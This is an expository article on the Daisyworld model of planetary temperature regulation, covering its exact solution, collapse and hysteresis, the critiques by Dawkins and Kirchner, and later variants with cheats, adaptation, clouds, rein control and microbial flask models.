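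Watson and Lovelock made this argument in 1983, using their simpler equation for local temperature. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Saunders used it as the starting point for an exact solution of the model, which people had mostly studied by computer simulation until then. Wood and colleagues explain that because the two daisy temperatures are equally far above and below the optimum, the planet's temperature can be removed from the equations. The temperature of one daisy colour can then be solved for, and everything else follows from it.

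The growth rate of both colours is 1 − 0.003265 × 5², or 0.918. The bare fraction is 0.3/0.918, or 0.327, which leaves 67.3 per cent of the planet under daisies. None of these figures depends on the star's brightness. As long as both colours survive, a brighter star changes only the proportions of black and white daisies, not the temperature of either kind, their growth rate or the total area they cover.

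Those proportions determine the planet's temperature. With the daisies' temperatures known, the equation for local temperature reduces to

*T*ₑ = 22.5 − 5(*w* − *b*)

and the albedo becomes 0.5 + 0.25(*w* − *b*). Putting both into the energy balance leaves one unknown, *w* − *b*. At standard brightness the answer is 0.131. This gives an albedo of 0.533 and a temperature of 21.8 °C, and one can check that the energy balances: the planet absorbs 917 × 0.467, or about 428 watts per square metre, and a surface at 21.8 °C radiates about 428. Since *w* and *b* add up to 0.673, white daisies cover 40 per cent of the planet and black ones 27 per cent.

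The same calculation at two other levels of brightness gives these results:

| | *L* = 0.8 | *L* = 1.0 | *L* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of a bare planet | 10.6 °C | 26.9 °C | 40.9 °C |
| Temperature with daisies | 24.6 °C | 21.8 °C | 20.1 °C |
| Black cover | 55% | 27% | 10% |
| White cover | 12% | 40% | 58% |
| Sunlight absorbed with daisies (watts per square metre) | 445 | 428 | 418 |

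The total cover is 67 per cent in every column, apart from rounding.

### A planet that cools as its sun brightens

The star becomes 50% brighter between the first column and the last. A bare planet warms by 30 degrees, but the planet with daisies cools by 4.5 degrees. It absorbs less sunlight under the brighter star because white daisies have spread over so much of its surface.

Unlike the thermostat in the heated room, which could only reduce the effect of a change in the weather, Daisyworld can reverse the effect of a change in sunlight. The daisies' own temperatures stay fixed, but the planet's temperature is an average over the surface, so it falls as white daisies at 17.5 °C replace black ones at 27.5 °C. Watson and Lovelock called this result "rather surprising" and proved that it holds whenever both colours are present, provided that heat flows from warm patches to cool ones.

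They also pointed out that the daisies return to fixed temperatures even though the planet contains no reference temperature. Lovelock put this more strongly in 1989, writing that the Daisyworld thermostat "has no set point". That is true of the mechanism, since nothing on the planet measures the temperature and compares it with 22.5 °C. But Lovelock and Watson wrote 22.5 °C into the growth curve of both kinds of daisy as the temperature at which they grow best, which is why the planet stays near it.

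In Saunders's solution, daisies of both colours survive from *L* = 0.75 to *L* = 1.38. Working directly from the 1983 values gives almost the same limits, 0.74 and 1.36. Over that range, a bare planet would warm from about 6 to 52 °C, but a planet with daisies cools from about 26 to 19 °C. The star brightens by 84 per cent across the range, whereas the sun has brightened by a little over 40 per cent since it formed.

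Some life on Daisyworld would survive without regulation, so a fair test of regulation compares it with daisies that cannot affect the temperature. In *Daisyworld revisited*, Lenton and Lovelock (2001) ran the model with "neutral" daisies, which have the same albedo as the ground. As the star brightened, these survived from *L* = 0.74 to 1.11, a span of 0.37. With black and white daisies, life survived from 0.68 to 1.50, a span of 0.82. The total area covered by daisies, summed across all levels of brightness, was about 2.8 times as large with regulation as without it.

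### Collapse

After the last black daisies disappear, the white daisies continue to regulate the temperature alone, but they no longer have a darker population to replace, so the planet starts to warm as the star brightens. At first the warming helps the white daisies, which have been below their optimum temperature. They reach that optimum, 22.5 °C, at a brightness of about 1.48, where they cover 70 per cent of the planet. Further warming harms them.

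The danger is now positive feedback. If some white daisies die, they expose darker ground, the planet warms, and more of them die. For a while, new seedlings limit this by growing in the space the dead daisies leave. With the 1983 values, they can no longer do so at a brightness of about 1.56. Just below that brightness, white daisies still cover 64 per cent of the planet and its temperature is 31 °C, warm but well within the viability range. Just above it, the daisies die out and the bare planet heats to 62 °C. Lenton and Lovelock place the collapse near 1.5, largely because their star delivers about 4 per cent more light at the same brightness setting.

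Dimming the star slightly does not bring the daisies back. On a bare planet, a white daisy is only five degrees cooler than the ground, so it cannot multiply until the ground has cooled to about 42 °C. For that, the star must dim to a brightness of around 1.2 on the 1983 values, or 1.16 in Lenton and Lovelock's run. Between that brightness and the point of collapse, the planet has two stable climates. At *L* = 1.4, it is at about 21 °C with white daisies and about 53 °C without them. Which climate it has depends on its history, an effect called *hysteresis*. A smaller version occurs at the cold end, where established black daisies survive under a star too dim for them to spread on a bare planet.

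Lenton and Lovelock also tested the model by killing half the daisies at each level of brightness. Over most of the range the temperature recovered quickly, and the disturbance shrank to about a third of its size within two cycles of the population equations. Recovery slowed as the limit approached, taking about 11 cycles just before the planet failed to recover at all. At a brightness of 1.35, halving the daisies caused a collapse, although an undisturbed planet would have lasted until 1.5. A steady temperature is therefore a poor indicator of how much disturbance the system can take.

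### What the model refutes

Daisyworld refutes the claim that living things could regulate a planet's environment only through foresight, planning or selection among planets. Because the claim is about what is possible, one counterexample is enough, even an imaginary one, as long as it breaks no rule of physics or biology.

In Daisyworld's equations, a daisy's growth depends on the present temperature where it stands and on how much bare ground is left, not on the future or the state of the planet as a whole. There is only one planet, so there can be no selection among planets, and the regulation comes entirely from selection among daisies. Dawkins had doubted that anyone could build a model of planetary regulation that works by ordinary selection within a planet, but Daisyworld is such a model.

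Kirchner objected that a model of fictional flowers on a fictional planet cannot be tested against observations. *What good are abstract and what-if models?* (2014) replies that abstract models serve a different purpose, which is to give "how-possibly" explanations that show how something could come about, whether or not it did. This is a good reply if Daisyworld is meant to refute a claim of impossibility, but it doesn't support using the model as evidence that the Earth regulates itself. Watson and Lovelock had already called any extrapolation to the Earth "rather tenuous".

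Much of the critics' argument still stands. Dawkins and Doolittle argued that planetary regulation could not be an adaptation of the planet, and on Daisyworld it isn't one. The 1983 model also doesn't overcome the argument about cheats, because a daisy's colour benefits the daisy directly and has no disadvantage, so the model contains no conflict between private and public interest.

Boyle thinks this concedes too much. He compares the two daisies to the two hormones that control blood sugar, one raising it and the other lowering it. In the body, natural selection explains why the right hormone acts at the right time. On Daisyworld, the colour that gains an advantage is the one that restores the temperature only because the modellers set it up that way. Wood and colleagues similarly call the original model a special case that is not common in nature. Its daisies change their own temperature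 and the planet's in the same direction, so whatever selection favours locally also corrects the planet's temperature.

The objection is right about the match between local and global effects, but some of the model's other assumptions are less contrived. Every known organism grows best within some range of conditions and worse on either side of it. *A synthetic microbial Daisyworld* (Maull, Pla Mauri and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to design a version made of living bacteria, with acidity in place of temperature. In laboratory measurements, the growth of *E. coli* plotted against acidity forms nearly the same humped curve as the daisies' growth plotted against temperature. The design uses two engineered strains that grow best at the same acidity, but one makes lactic acid and the other makes ammonia, which neutralises acid. In simulations, the pair held the acidity steady over a wide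 range of disturbances.

A working flask of these bacteria would prove that living cells can regulate their surroundings as the daisies do. It would not answer Boyle, because the engineers would have chosen two strains with opposite effects and a shared optimum, just as Watson and Lovelock chose their daisies. One would have to change those choices to find out how much of the regulation depends on them.

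## Which changes to Daisyworld destroy regulation

Critics of Daisyworld object that Watson and Lovelock built the regulation in by making every daisy change its own temperature and the planet's in the same direction. Later modellers accept this description. In *Environmental regulation can arise under minimal assumptions*, McDonald-Gibson, Dyke and colleagues (2008) observe that many models, including Daisyworld, depend on the assumption that traits which help regulate the planet also benefit the organisms that carry them.

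Modellers have spent decades changing this and other assumptions to see whether regulation survives. Letting the daisies adapt to heat sounded reasonable but severely weakened regulation, while some changes that sounded fatal to it barely weakened it.

### Traits that make the environment worse

Kirchner gives the most general version of the criticism, that selection favours any trait that gives its bearers an advantage over others, whether the trait improves or degrades their shared environment. He says he has never raised the problem of cheats, and his argument doesn't depend on it, because it applies even to traits that don't burden their bearers.

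Legumes keep as much nitrogen as they can in nodules on their roots and enrich the soil only with what leaks out. Other organisms spread by hoarding nutrients, which depletes their surroundings. As nutrients become scarcer, efficient hoarders gain a larger advantage, so hoarding spreads even faster.

In 1989 Kirchner changed a single parameter of Daisyworld, in a way he considers biologically plausible, and got a planet with two stable climates, both away from the best temperature for life. The 1983 equations show how easily that can happen. Suppose that black daisies grow best at a temperature *D* degrees higher than white daisies do, and let *m* be the number of degrees by which bare ground is warmer than the midpoint between the two preferences. Black daisies are still five degrees warmer than bare ground, and white ones five degrees cooler. As long as both can grow, the difference in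 their growth rates is

*β*(black) − *β*(white) = −0.00653 × (10 − *D*) × *m*

In the original model, *D* is zero. If the ground is five degrees too warm, black daisies grow more slowly than white ones by 0.33, so their share of the daisies falls and the planet cools. This correction weakens as *D* increases. It vanishes at *D* = 10, because a change in the planet's temperature then helps or harms both colours equally. Above 10 the effect reverses, and the share of black daisies grows when the planet is already too warm.

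When *D* = 20, with black daisies preferring 32.5 °C and white ones 12.5 °C, a planet under a star of standard brightness settles either at about 42 °C with only black daisies or at about 4 °C with only white ones. Each daisy still has the same humped growth curve, and the colours still compete for the same ground, but their competition now drives the planet away from intermediate temperatures. Kirchner is therefore right that selection among daisies does not regulate the planet by itself. The daisies' preferences and their effects on temperature must also be related in the right way.

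### Cheats do little harm

Dawkins predicted that a daisy that saved energy by not making pigment, but still benefited from the climate the other daisies maintained, would undermine the system. Lovelock tested this in a 1992 paper by adding a grey daisy, which has no effect on temperature because its albedo is the same as the ground's.

Lenton and Lovelock gave the grey daisies, or cheats, a 5 per cent growth advantage, and life still survived over the same range of stellar brightness. They also varied the star's brightness slightly and measured how far the daisies damped the resulting temperature swings. On their scale, 0 means that the temperature swings as far as it would on a bare planet, and −1 means that it swings half as far. The average was −3.94 in the original model and −4.95 with cheats, so the cheats improved regulation by this measure.

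Wherever black and white daisies live together, bare ground is at 22.5 °C, midway between their temperatures. A grey daisy is as warm as the ground, which is ideal for it, while the other two are five degrees from their ideal. The grey cheats therefore do spread, and would outgrow the others even without the advantage of saving on pigment. Wood and colleagues report that J. S. Lansing and others confirmed this in 1998, when they removed that advantage and got much the same behaviour. In *Maximisation Principles and Daisyworld*, Ackland finds that as the star brightens, the planet has black daisies alone, then black with grey, grey alone, grey with white, and finally white alone.

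When only grey daisies grow, nothing regulates the temperature, so it rises with the star's brightness. But once the ground passes 25 °C, white daisies return because they are closer than grey ones to the ideal temperature. Black daisies return below 20 °C for the same reason. With the 1983 values, and if grey daisies gain no advantage from doing without pigment, the planet stays between 20 and 25 °C while the brightness doubles from 0.71 to 1.43. Without grey daisies, the planet would have overcorrected and cooled by several degrees.

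Cheats grow faster because they make less pigment, and this delays the return of the other colours. Cheats that grow 5 per cent faster can keep out the other colours at temperatures between about 18.5 and 26.5 °C, and those that grow 20 per cent faster can do so between 15 and 30 °C. Regulation still resumes, but only after the planet's temperature has drifted further.

A daisy's pigment, unlike the microbes' cooling gas, gives a private benefit to the daisy that makes it. This benefit grows as the planet moves away from the ideal temperature, until it outweighs the disadvantage of making the pigment. Lenton and Lovelock conclude that regulation can emerge only from traits whose benefits to the individuals carrying them outweigh their disadvantages. This answers Dawkins's objection for daisies, but it gives no reason to expect cheats to be harmless where the benefit spreads through the whole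 atmosphere.

### Daisies that get used to the heat

In the original model, every daisy's preferred temperature is fixed at 22.5 °C. But black daisies that share the planet with white ones live at 27.5 °C, and a mutant that preferred that temperature would grow faster there. White daisies would likewise gain if they preferred 17.5 °C. If both colours adapted, *D* would be 10, and the planet's temperature would no longer affect the competition between them. Saunders recognised in 1994 that selection might move the preferences towards these values, and found that this shift narrowed the range over which the daisies regulate.

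The geochemist Ralph Keeling had already built a more destructive case in 1991. He added a plant that he called kudzu, after the fast-spreading vine. It has the same albedo as the black daisies but grows best at 33 °C. On warm patches it outgrows the black daisies until they die out. It then heats the planet until the white daisies die too, at a solar brightness they would normally survive. Kudzu alone can regulate the temperature only weakly, and eventually everything dies. Its optimum temperature is 10.5 degrees above that of the white daisies, just past the gap at which the feedback reverses with the 1983 values.

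Lenton and Lovelock reply that anyone can engineer a Daisyworld that destroys itself, but that this matters only if natural selection could produce one. Robertson and Robinson (1998) addressed this in *Darwinian Daisyworld* by letting each daisy population's preferred temperature shift gradually towards the prevailing temperature, and the planet lost its ability to regulate. As the star brightened, the established black daisies came to prefer higher temperatures instead of giving up space to white ones. Wood and colleagues note that even slow adaptation tended to have this effect. Robertson and Robinson inferred a trade-off between organisms' ability to collectively regulate their environment and to adapt to it.

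Critics found several faults in the paper. It gave too little detail for others to reproduce the model easily. The model let the daisies' temperature preferences evolve but not their colour, although selection could act on either. It also moved those preferences straight towards the prevailing temperature instead of letting them change through mutation and selection, and it allowed life to flourish near absolute zero.

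Wood and colleagues add that one should not expect organisms capable of unlimited adaptation to regulate their environment, because "they have no need to do so". This is a poor defence, because need doesn't explain why the original daisies regulate the temperature either. They do so because the wrong temperature slows their growth. If daisies can adapt to any temperature, temperature no longer limits their growth, and the feedback disappears.

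The complaint about absolute zero leads to a better reply. Real enzymes and membranes fail outside certain temperatures, and organisms that live near those limits often grow slowly even when they are well adapted. In 2000 Lenton and Lovelock therefore multiplied the growth curve by a second one:

*β* = [1 − *k*(*T* − *T*ₚ)²] × [1 − *k*′(*T*ₚ − *T*ᵢ)²]

*T* is the daisy's temperature, *T*ₚ is the temperature it has evolved to prefer, and *T*ᵢ is a fixed ideal set by chemistry. The constants *k* and *k*′ determine how steeply growth falls. If *k*′ equals *k*, a daisy whose preferred temperature has moved ten degrees from the ideal can reach only 67 per cent of full growth, even at the temperature it prefers. This limits adaptation, and regulation returns. Regulation also persisted under changes in the steepness and shape of the second curve.

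But the measurements that Lenton and Lovelock published a year later partly support Robertson and Robinson. With limited adaptation, life survives at brightnesses from 0.51 to 2.32, more than twice the original range. The average damping weakens from −3.94 to −0.43, so the planet's temperature swings about 70 per cent as far as a bare planet's, compared with about 20 per cent in the original model. The daisies survive over a wider range of brightness partly because they tolerate a less steady temperature. A long-lived biosphere may therefore have survived more through adaptation than through regulation.

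The outcome also depends on whether adapted daisies replace the original ones or join them. Lenton and Lovelock ran the model with all four types together, using black daisies that preferred 22.5 or 27.5 °C and white daisies that preferred 22.5 or 17.5 °C. The range of regulation was the same as before. The original types dominated at both extremes of brightness, where the adapted types would have failed.

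### When colour evolves as well

Adaptation has an advantage in Robertson and Robinson's model because colour cannot evolve in response. Lenton and Lovelock instead fixed the daisies' temperature preferences and let colour mutate. They started with a single grey daisy that had no effect on temperature, and let its descendants become darker or paler in albedo steps of 0.05. Darker mutants spread while the planet was cold, and paler and paler ones took over as the star brightened. Regulation therefore evolved even though the model did not start with black and white daisies. When daisies could become perfect reflectors, life lasted until a brightness of 3.2, at which a bare planet would be at 130 °C.

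This weakens the complaint that Watson and Lovelock picked exactly the two species they needed, but the model still assumes that a pale mutant cools both itself and the planet. Regulation also depends on mutants appearing early enough. In two of ten runs with a low mutation rate, no new colour ever established a substantial population, and life died out at a brightness of about 1.1, much as it does when daisies have no effect on the temperature.

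Williams and Noble (2005) let colour and preferred temperature evolve together, on a grid of patches that each hold one daisy. A daisy was more likely to colonise a neighbouring patch if its preference was close to the local temperature. With no limits on adaptation, the planet lost regulation, as in Robertson and Robinson's model, and a limit like Lenton and Lovelock's restored it. Regulation also returned without a limit if colour mutated fast enough relative to preference. When colour mutated much more slowly, the daisies adapted to each new temperature before suitable colours could appear.

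When colour mutated faster still, the planet went through a series of steady periods. In each one, the daisies shared a preferred temperature and held the planet near it, which kept mutants with other preferences from getting established. Eventually the star became too bright for the daisies to compensate, and the population collapsed. Survivors or newcomers that preferred a higher temperature then began another steady period at a higher temperature. *The Circular Logic of Gaia (2015)* similarly defines Gaian regulation in terms of "fragile hysteresis loops", a definition that includes sudden failure.

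In 2006 Wood and others let both colour and preferred temperature evolve on a two-dimensional planet where heat takes time to build up and spread. The population, temperature and average colour rose and fell in regular cycles of hundreds of daisy generations. When the planet was crowded, dark daisies evolved a preference for high temperatures. They heated the planet and slowed the growth of every daisy, including themselves, but on a crowded planet a daisy only has to grow faster than its neighbours to take the next vacant site. These daisies are more damaging cheats than Lovelock's grey ones, because they push the temperature in the wrong direction.

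The cheats' success caused the population to crash. Daisies survived better in areas without cheats, then spread into the empty land and restored the temperature. Crowding and cheats then returned. The recovery works like the example of the two ponds, except that the crash separates the groups. Life persisted through these cycles over a range of brightness. But when mutation was slow, daisies with different preferences could coexist in separate areas and work against each other, which sometimes killed everything.

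### Clouds over the black daisies

In their 1983 paper, Watson and Lovelock tried to break their own model by supposing that warm air rising from black daisies forms white clouds, with an albedo of 0.8, directly above them. Black daisies are still warmer than white ones, but now both colours cool the planet. A cooler planet favours the warmer daisies, so the black ones spread, cool the planet further and drive the white ones to extinction.

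Even so, the black daisies hold the planet's temperature fairly steady, though below the temperature that suits them best. Once they have cooled the planet below that point, any further spread cools it more and slows their growth. If they die back, the clouds thin and the planet warms.

The cloud model is a partial exception to Kirchner's remark in 2003 that, as far as he knew, every later Daisyworld kept the built-in bias of the original. In this model, a black daisy's warmth helps the daisy but has a side effect that makes a cold planet colder. The result shows that regulation needs less than the original model assumes, since a single type that harms its own environment can regulate it. It also shows that regulation may still leave organisms in harsh conditions. Kirchner agrees that such feedbacks stabilise the environment near the limits of what the organisms can bear, but compares them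 to parked cars that keep a drunk driver's truck on the road when it hits them.

Watson and Lovelock were more optimistic, writing that however one changed the feedbacks, "the worst that can happen is that we lose the less well-adapted ...". Kudzu and unlimited adaptation are counterexamples. The cloud model changes how daisies affect the planet, but the daisies survive because their growth curve stays fixed and humped.

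Daisyworld can still regulate its temperature when one colour temporarily disappears. Joel Cohen and Andrew Rich reported in 2000 that stronger direct competition, such as plants poisoning their neighbours, can prevent black and white daisies from living together. The temperature then drops sharply when white daisies take over. Lenton and Lovelock confirmed this but found that life lasted over the same range of brightness and that average damping improved to −5.65, because a single colour does not overcorrect, although the planet supported about 18 per cent less life.

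### Late responses and broken ground

A delay in the daisies' response to temperature can stop the planet from settling at a steady temperature. If their growth depends on an earlier temperature, black daisies keep spreading after the planet is warm enough, and it overheats. White daisies then spread for too long and cool it too much. S. De Gregorio and others analysed such delays in 1992. When growth depends mainly on the temperature at one past time, the planet settles if the delay is short, but can oscillate indefinitely if the delay exceeds roughly 1/[*γ*(1 − *γ*)], where *γ* is the death rate. For the original death rate of 0.3, this limit is about 4.8 units of time, a little longer than the average daisy's life. If recent temperatures count most and the influence of older ones fades steadily, the planet settles no matter how slowly that influence fades.

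Giving the planet a heat capacity, so that it takes time to warm and cool, is enough to produce lasting oscillations in the original two-colour model, but not on a two-dimensional planet whose daisies can mutate only in colour. Wood and colleagues reject a claim from 1990 that Daisyworld tends towards chaos. The model behind that claim made the whole planet's temperature jump once per generation and raised the birth rate fourfold, but its average temperature still stayed near the optimum.

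In the simplest two-dimensional version of Daisyworld, no regulation emerged when new daisies were black or white in proportion to the numbers of each colour on the whole planet. Regulation did emerge when each new daisy took the colour of a neighbour, because a daisy that improved its surroundings then also improved the ground where its own offspring would grow.

In 1997, Werner von Bloh and others tested the effect of habitat destruction by making randomly chosen sites permanently barren. At first this hardly affected the temperature, because heat flowed from the barren sites to the vegetation next to them. Regulation began to fail once 40.8 per cent of the sites were barren. At about that point, barren sites link up across the planet and cut the vegetation into islands. Daisies can then compete only within their own island, so better-suited colours cannot invade an island that started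 with unsuitable ones. Chance also has more influence in small populations.

The pattern of destruction matters as well as the amount. When the modellers confined the daisies to separate squares and shrank the squares, regulation weakened immediately. A survey that measured only the total area of vegetation would therefore not reveal the danger.

### Conditions for regulation

The failures in these models come from different causes, and some are much worse than others.

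| Condition | What happens if it fails | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the environment benefits the individual more than it costs | Cheats spread; regulation returns only if conditions become bad enough for the benefit to exceed the cost | Grey daisies |
| The type that gains from a disturbance also opposes it | The planet may run to one of two extremes, or lose a type and settle away from the optimum | Kirchner's altered Daisyworld; kudzu; clouds |
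| Growth slows when conditions move too far either way, and adaptation cannot remove this penalty | Organisms change their preferences while the temperature drifts | Robertson and Robinson |
| Useful variation in the regulating trait appears quickly enough | Organisms adapt first, or die before a suitable type evolves | Williams and Noble; mutation of colour |
| Individuals change their own surroundings, and their offspring grow nearby | Selection cannot favour the colour that corrects the temperature | Uniform temperature; planet-wide seeding |
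| Growth responds to recent conditions | The temperature overshoots and may oscillate indefinitely | Models with delays or heat capacity |
| Competing types can reach each other | Unsuitable types survive in isolated patches, and regulation gradually fails | Barren sites, above about 41 per cent |

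## Regulation in models that do not assume helpful organisms

In Watson and Lovelock's cloud model, black daisies keep the planet's temperature fairly steady, even though they cool it below the temperature that suits them best. Regulation like this can also happen without clouds. Under the general principle of *rein control*, any population that grows only within a limited range of conditions, and changes those conditions strongly enough, can hold them steady whether it pushes them up or down.

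Manfred Clynes, who studied how the body regulates itself, coined the term "rein control" in 1969. A rein can pull a horse's head to one side but cannot push it back, so a rider needs two. Clynes thought that many of the body's controls come in pairs for the same reason. A gland cannot release a negative amount of a hormone, so the opposite effect requires a second hormone. In 1998 Peter Saunders, who had earlier solved Daisyworld exactly, and two colleagues applied the idea to blood sugar, which insulin lowers and glucagon raises. Dyke (2009), in *The Daisyworld Control System*, points out that when insulin fails in their model, blood sugar is still held at a limit, but one that is too high.

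A single rein can therefore regulate, though not at a comfortable level. In *Homeostasis and rein control*, Harvey (2004) applied this idea to a much simplified Daisyworld and found that a hat-shaped response to the environment can produce regulation when combined with any feedback, positive or negative.

### One kind of life

Harvey's version has no birth or death rates, and the area that life covers depends directly on temperature. Suppose that life covers the whole planet at 22.5 °C and that its cover falls evenly to zero at 12.5 °C and 32.5 °C. Suppose too that full cover warms the planet by 30 degrees, half cover by 15, and so on. If *F* is the temperature the planet would have without life, and *C* is the fraction that life covers, the actual temperature is

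*T* = *F* + 30*C*

Above 22.5 °C, the cover is (32.5 − *T*)/10. Putting this into the equation gives *T* = (*F* + 97.5)/4, so the planet warms by only one degree for every four degrees of forcing. As *F* rises from −7.5 to 32.5 °C, the actual temperature rises from 22.5 to 32.5 °C.

If full cover instead cools the planet by 30 degrees, the same steps give *T* = (*F* + 37.5)/4, with *T* now on the cool side of the optimum. When *F* rises from 12.5 to 52.5 °C, the actual temperature rises from 12.5 to 22.5 °C. The table shows both cases for a planet where life has spread as far as it can.

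| Temperature without life | With warming life | Cover | With cooling life | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7.5 °C | 22.5 °C | 100% | −7.5 °C | 0 |
| 2.5 °C | 25 °C | 75% | 2.5 °C | 0 |
| 12.5 °C | 27.5 °C | 50% | 12.5 °C | 0 |
| 22.5 °C | 30 °C | 25% | 15 °C | 25% |
| 32.5 °C | 32.5 °C | 0 | 17.5 °C | 50% |
| 42.5 °C | 42.5 °C | 0 | 20 °C | 75% |
| 52.5 °C | 52.5 °C | 0 | 22.5 °C | 100% |

When life warms its planet, the temperature settles above life's optimum of 22.5 °C because it cannot stay below it. Below the optimum, one degree of warming lets life cover another tenth of the planet, which adds three more degrees. This positive feedback drives the temperature up past the optimum. Above the optimum, one degree of warming kills a tenth of the cover, which removes three degrees of its warming effect. The feedback becomes negative, as it does for black daisies on Daisyworld.

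Regulation of this kind can be bad for the organisms responsible for it. When *F* is 22.5 °C, life with no effect on temperature would cover the whole planet, but life that warms the planet heats it to 30 °C and covers only a quarter of it. With regulation, however, life can survive across a 40-degree range of forcing instead of a 20-degree range.

Even that benefit depends on the planet's history. On a frozen planet that gradually warms, warming life can't start until *F* reaches 12.5 °C, and it dies out at 32.5 °C, so it lasts no longer than life with no effect on temperature. It gains the other 20 degrees only if it is already established when the planet cools. Cooling life does best under a brightening star. Dyke and Harvey (2006), in *Pushing Up The Daisies*, found this pattern in a two-colour version of Harvey's model. On their arbitrary temperature scale, daisies could live between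 90 and 110. As the star warmed, black daisies on their own survived from 90 to 110, and white daisies on their own survived from 90 to 140.

Making the daisies hardier did not raise the upper limit. When Dyke and Harvey widened the viability range from 20 units to 30, a planet of white daisies still collapsed at 140, because the limit depends on how much a full cover of daisies can cool the planet. With both colours present, the span of forcing they could survive shrank from 58.7 units to 47.3. The hardier black daisies survived in the heat and kept warming the planet, so the white daisies had to offset that warming too. In *Hysteresis and the Limits of Homeostasis*, Dyke and Harvey (2005) got the same result from two imaginary solar-powered cable cars joined by a spring. When each car responded to light from a wider range of angles, the two pulled against each other and could not follow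 the light as far.

### Two kinds of life

If warming and cooling life on the same planet have the same temperature preferences, their effects cancel, so regulation requires them to respond differently to temperature. Suppose the warming kind grows best at 17.5 °C and the cooling kind at 27.5 °C, and they do not compete. Between those temperatures, *T* = (*F* + 135)/7, where *T* is the planet's temperature and *F* is the forcing, both in °C. A 70-degree change in forcing therefore changes the temperature by only 10 degrees.

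If the warming and cooling kinds swap temperature preferences, the middle temperature becomes unstable, because each kind pushes the temperature towards its own optimum and away from the other's. With *F* at 22.5 °C, the planet settles either at 33.75 °C with only warming life or at 11.25 °C with only cooling life. The surviving kind still regulates the temperature, but on the far side of its own optimum. Kirchner's altered Daisyworld, with one hot climate and one cold one, has the same structure. The mismatch he introduced makes the regulated climate much worse for life but does not eliminate regulation.

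Competition for space improves regulation. Dyke compared how two types of organism with opposite effects on an environmental variable behaved when each had its own space and when they shared space. When they shared space, they had to grow equally fast, like the daisies on Daisyworld, so the variable stayed at the level where their growth curves crossed.

These examples bear on an objection Dyke calls "Lucky Gaia". Organisms may raise or lower a variable, and a rise may help or harm them. Two of the four combinations give negative feedback and two give positive, so life seems as likely to destabilise a planet as to stabilise it. Kirchner argued in 2002 that stabilisation is even less likely than this, because positive feedback would tend to push a planet out of any steady state it had reached.

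His argument treats each organism as having one kind of feedback. An organism with a humped growth curve has positive feedback on one side of its optimum temperature and negative feedback on the other, and the positive feedback can carry the planet across to the negative side. But the organism's effect on temperature has to be strong enough. If full cover warmed the planet by only 5 degrees, each degree of forcing would move the temperature by two degrees on the cool side of the optimum and by two-thirds of a degree on the warm side, so life would amplify disturbances on the cool side more than it damped them on the warm side.

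### Microbes in a flask

Rein control explains how a population can limit a variable such as temperature, but organisms also need materials, which they can use up. In 1999 Keith Downing and Peter Zvirinsky simulated microbes that took up some chemicals and released others, and found that recycling and chemical regulation could arise together. The microbes competed as individuals, so the result did not require selection between communities. However, McDonald-Gibson and colleagues note that the microbes' fitness depended on a ratio of chemicals that the modellers had set in advance, so the result still required a target.

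In 2007 Hywel Williams and Timothy Lenton introduced the "flask" model, which separates what a microbe eats from its other effects on its surroundings. *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales*, by Lenton, Daines and colleagues, describes the model and its successors. Nutrients flow into a well-mixed container, and fluid flows out. The first microbes are identical, but mutation changes which nutrients their descendants take up and release, how they alter conditions such as temperature, and which conditions suit them. A microbe divides once it has eaten enough. Its effect on temperature is a by-product that gives it no advantage over its neighbours.

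Recycling appeared reliably. Waste is an unused resource, so a mutant that can live on it has a supply of food to itself. Once every chemical that some microbes consume is released by others, the community can grow beyond what the inflow alone would support. If each atom has a 90 per cent chance of re-use before it washes out, microbes will use it ten times on average. Ordinary selection among individuals is enough to produce recycling, because each microbe benefits directly from what it eats.

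Temperature was regulated less reliably. When the microbes could adapt to any conditions, the modellers saw mutants they called "rebels". A rebel multiplied quickly on a neglected nutrient, and its by-products moved conditions away from those to which most of the community had adapted. The population crashed and usually recovered, but sometimes everything in the flask died. The rebels were not cheats, because they did not avoid any burden that other microbes carried.

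In a later version, all the microbes had the same fixed preference, and regulation appeared either above or below the optimum. This is rein control with a single rein, as on the warming planet. When *F* is 22.5 °C, warming life holds that planet at 30 °C and covers 25 per cent of it. A mutation that doubles the warming effect reduces cover to 14 per cent and raises the temperature by only about one degree, but a mutation that reverses the effect lowers the temperature to 15 °C. Lenton and colleagues likewise report that the population in the flask shrank or expanded, offsetting changes in the strength of its effect, but that changes of sign could switch the flask from one side of the optimum to the other.

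Williams and Lenton needed selection between communities to bring conditions closer to the optimum. In 2008 they connected flasks with slow mixing between them and again gave all the microbes the same preference. Communities that improved their own flask became denser and sent out more migrants, which could rebuild the same community in neighbouring flasks. Over time, average conditions improved. In another version, this process let recyclers spread even when recycling reduced a microbe's fitness and cheats had the advantage within each flask.

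The result depends on neighbouring communities inheriting enough from their source, and whether they could was the main doubt about ecosystems as units of selection. There is some laboratory support for such inheritance. Lenton and colleagues cite experiments in which artificial selection changed the effects of whole microbial communities, and others in which the most efficient community came to dominate when several were mixed. But this process cannot regulate a gas that mixes through the whole atmosphere, because all communities are exposed to the same concentration of it.

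### When preferences and effects both evolve

McDonald-Gibson and colleagues dropped the shared preference that Williams and Lenton had relied on, and kept everything in one container. The environment in their model is a single number between 0 and 100, which could stand for acidity or the concentration of a gas. Each organism has two genes, both of which can mutate. One sets the level at which it grows best, anywhere from 15 to 85, and it can't grow more than 5 units from that level. The other determines whether it raises or lowers the level for everyone. No level within the habitable range is better for life than any other, unlike in Daisyworld, where all daisies grow best at 22.5 °C.

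In a simplified version with 2,000 organisms, Dyke found that such organisms adapted to whatever level the forcing produced, as one would expect, as long as they had no effect on the environment. But when each could move the level by 0.05 units, so that together they could move it by 100, the level stopped rising at about 15 and stayed there until the forcing reached about 110. Over that period the organisms' preferences hardly changed, but the balance between those that raised the level and those that lowered it shifted steadily. Dyke at first suspected that the modellers had happened on unusual parameter values, but he rewrote the model himself, simplified it several times, and kept getting the same result.

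The level keeps changing until it reaches a point where two groups of organisms can hold it steady. Suppose that the organisms best adapted to the present level are raisers, meaning that they push it up. As they multiply, they push it past the level they prefer, which favours organisms with higher preferences. If those are also raisers, the level keeps climbing until it suits some lowerers, which push it down. If the raisers prefer a level of 25 and the lowerers 30, the level can settle in between. If it drifts towards 30, the lowerers multiply and bring it back down, and if it drifts towards 25, the raisers multiply and push it back up. If the raisers instead preferred 30 and the lowerers 25, whichever group grew would move the level further in its own favour, so the pair could not last.

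Selection in this model acts only on organisms' preferences. Their effects on the environment change because particular effects happen to accompany the preferences that succeed. Selection between communities plays no part. Regulation depends mainly on two assumptions, that organisms have a limited viability range and that their numbers can change the environment faster than new mutants can adapt to it.

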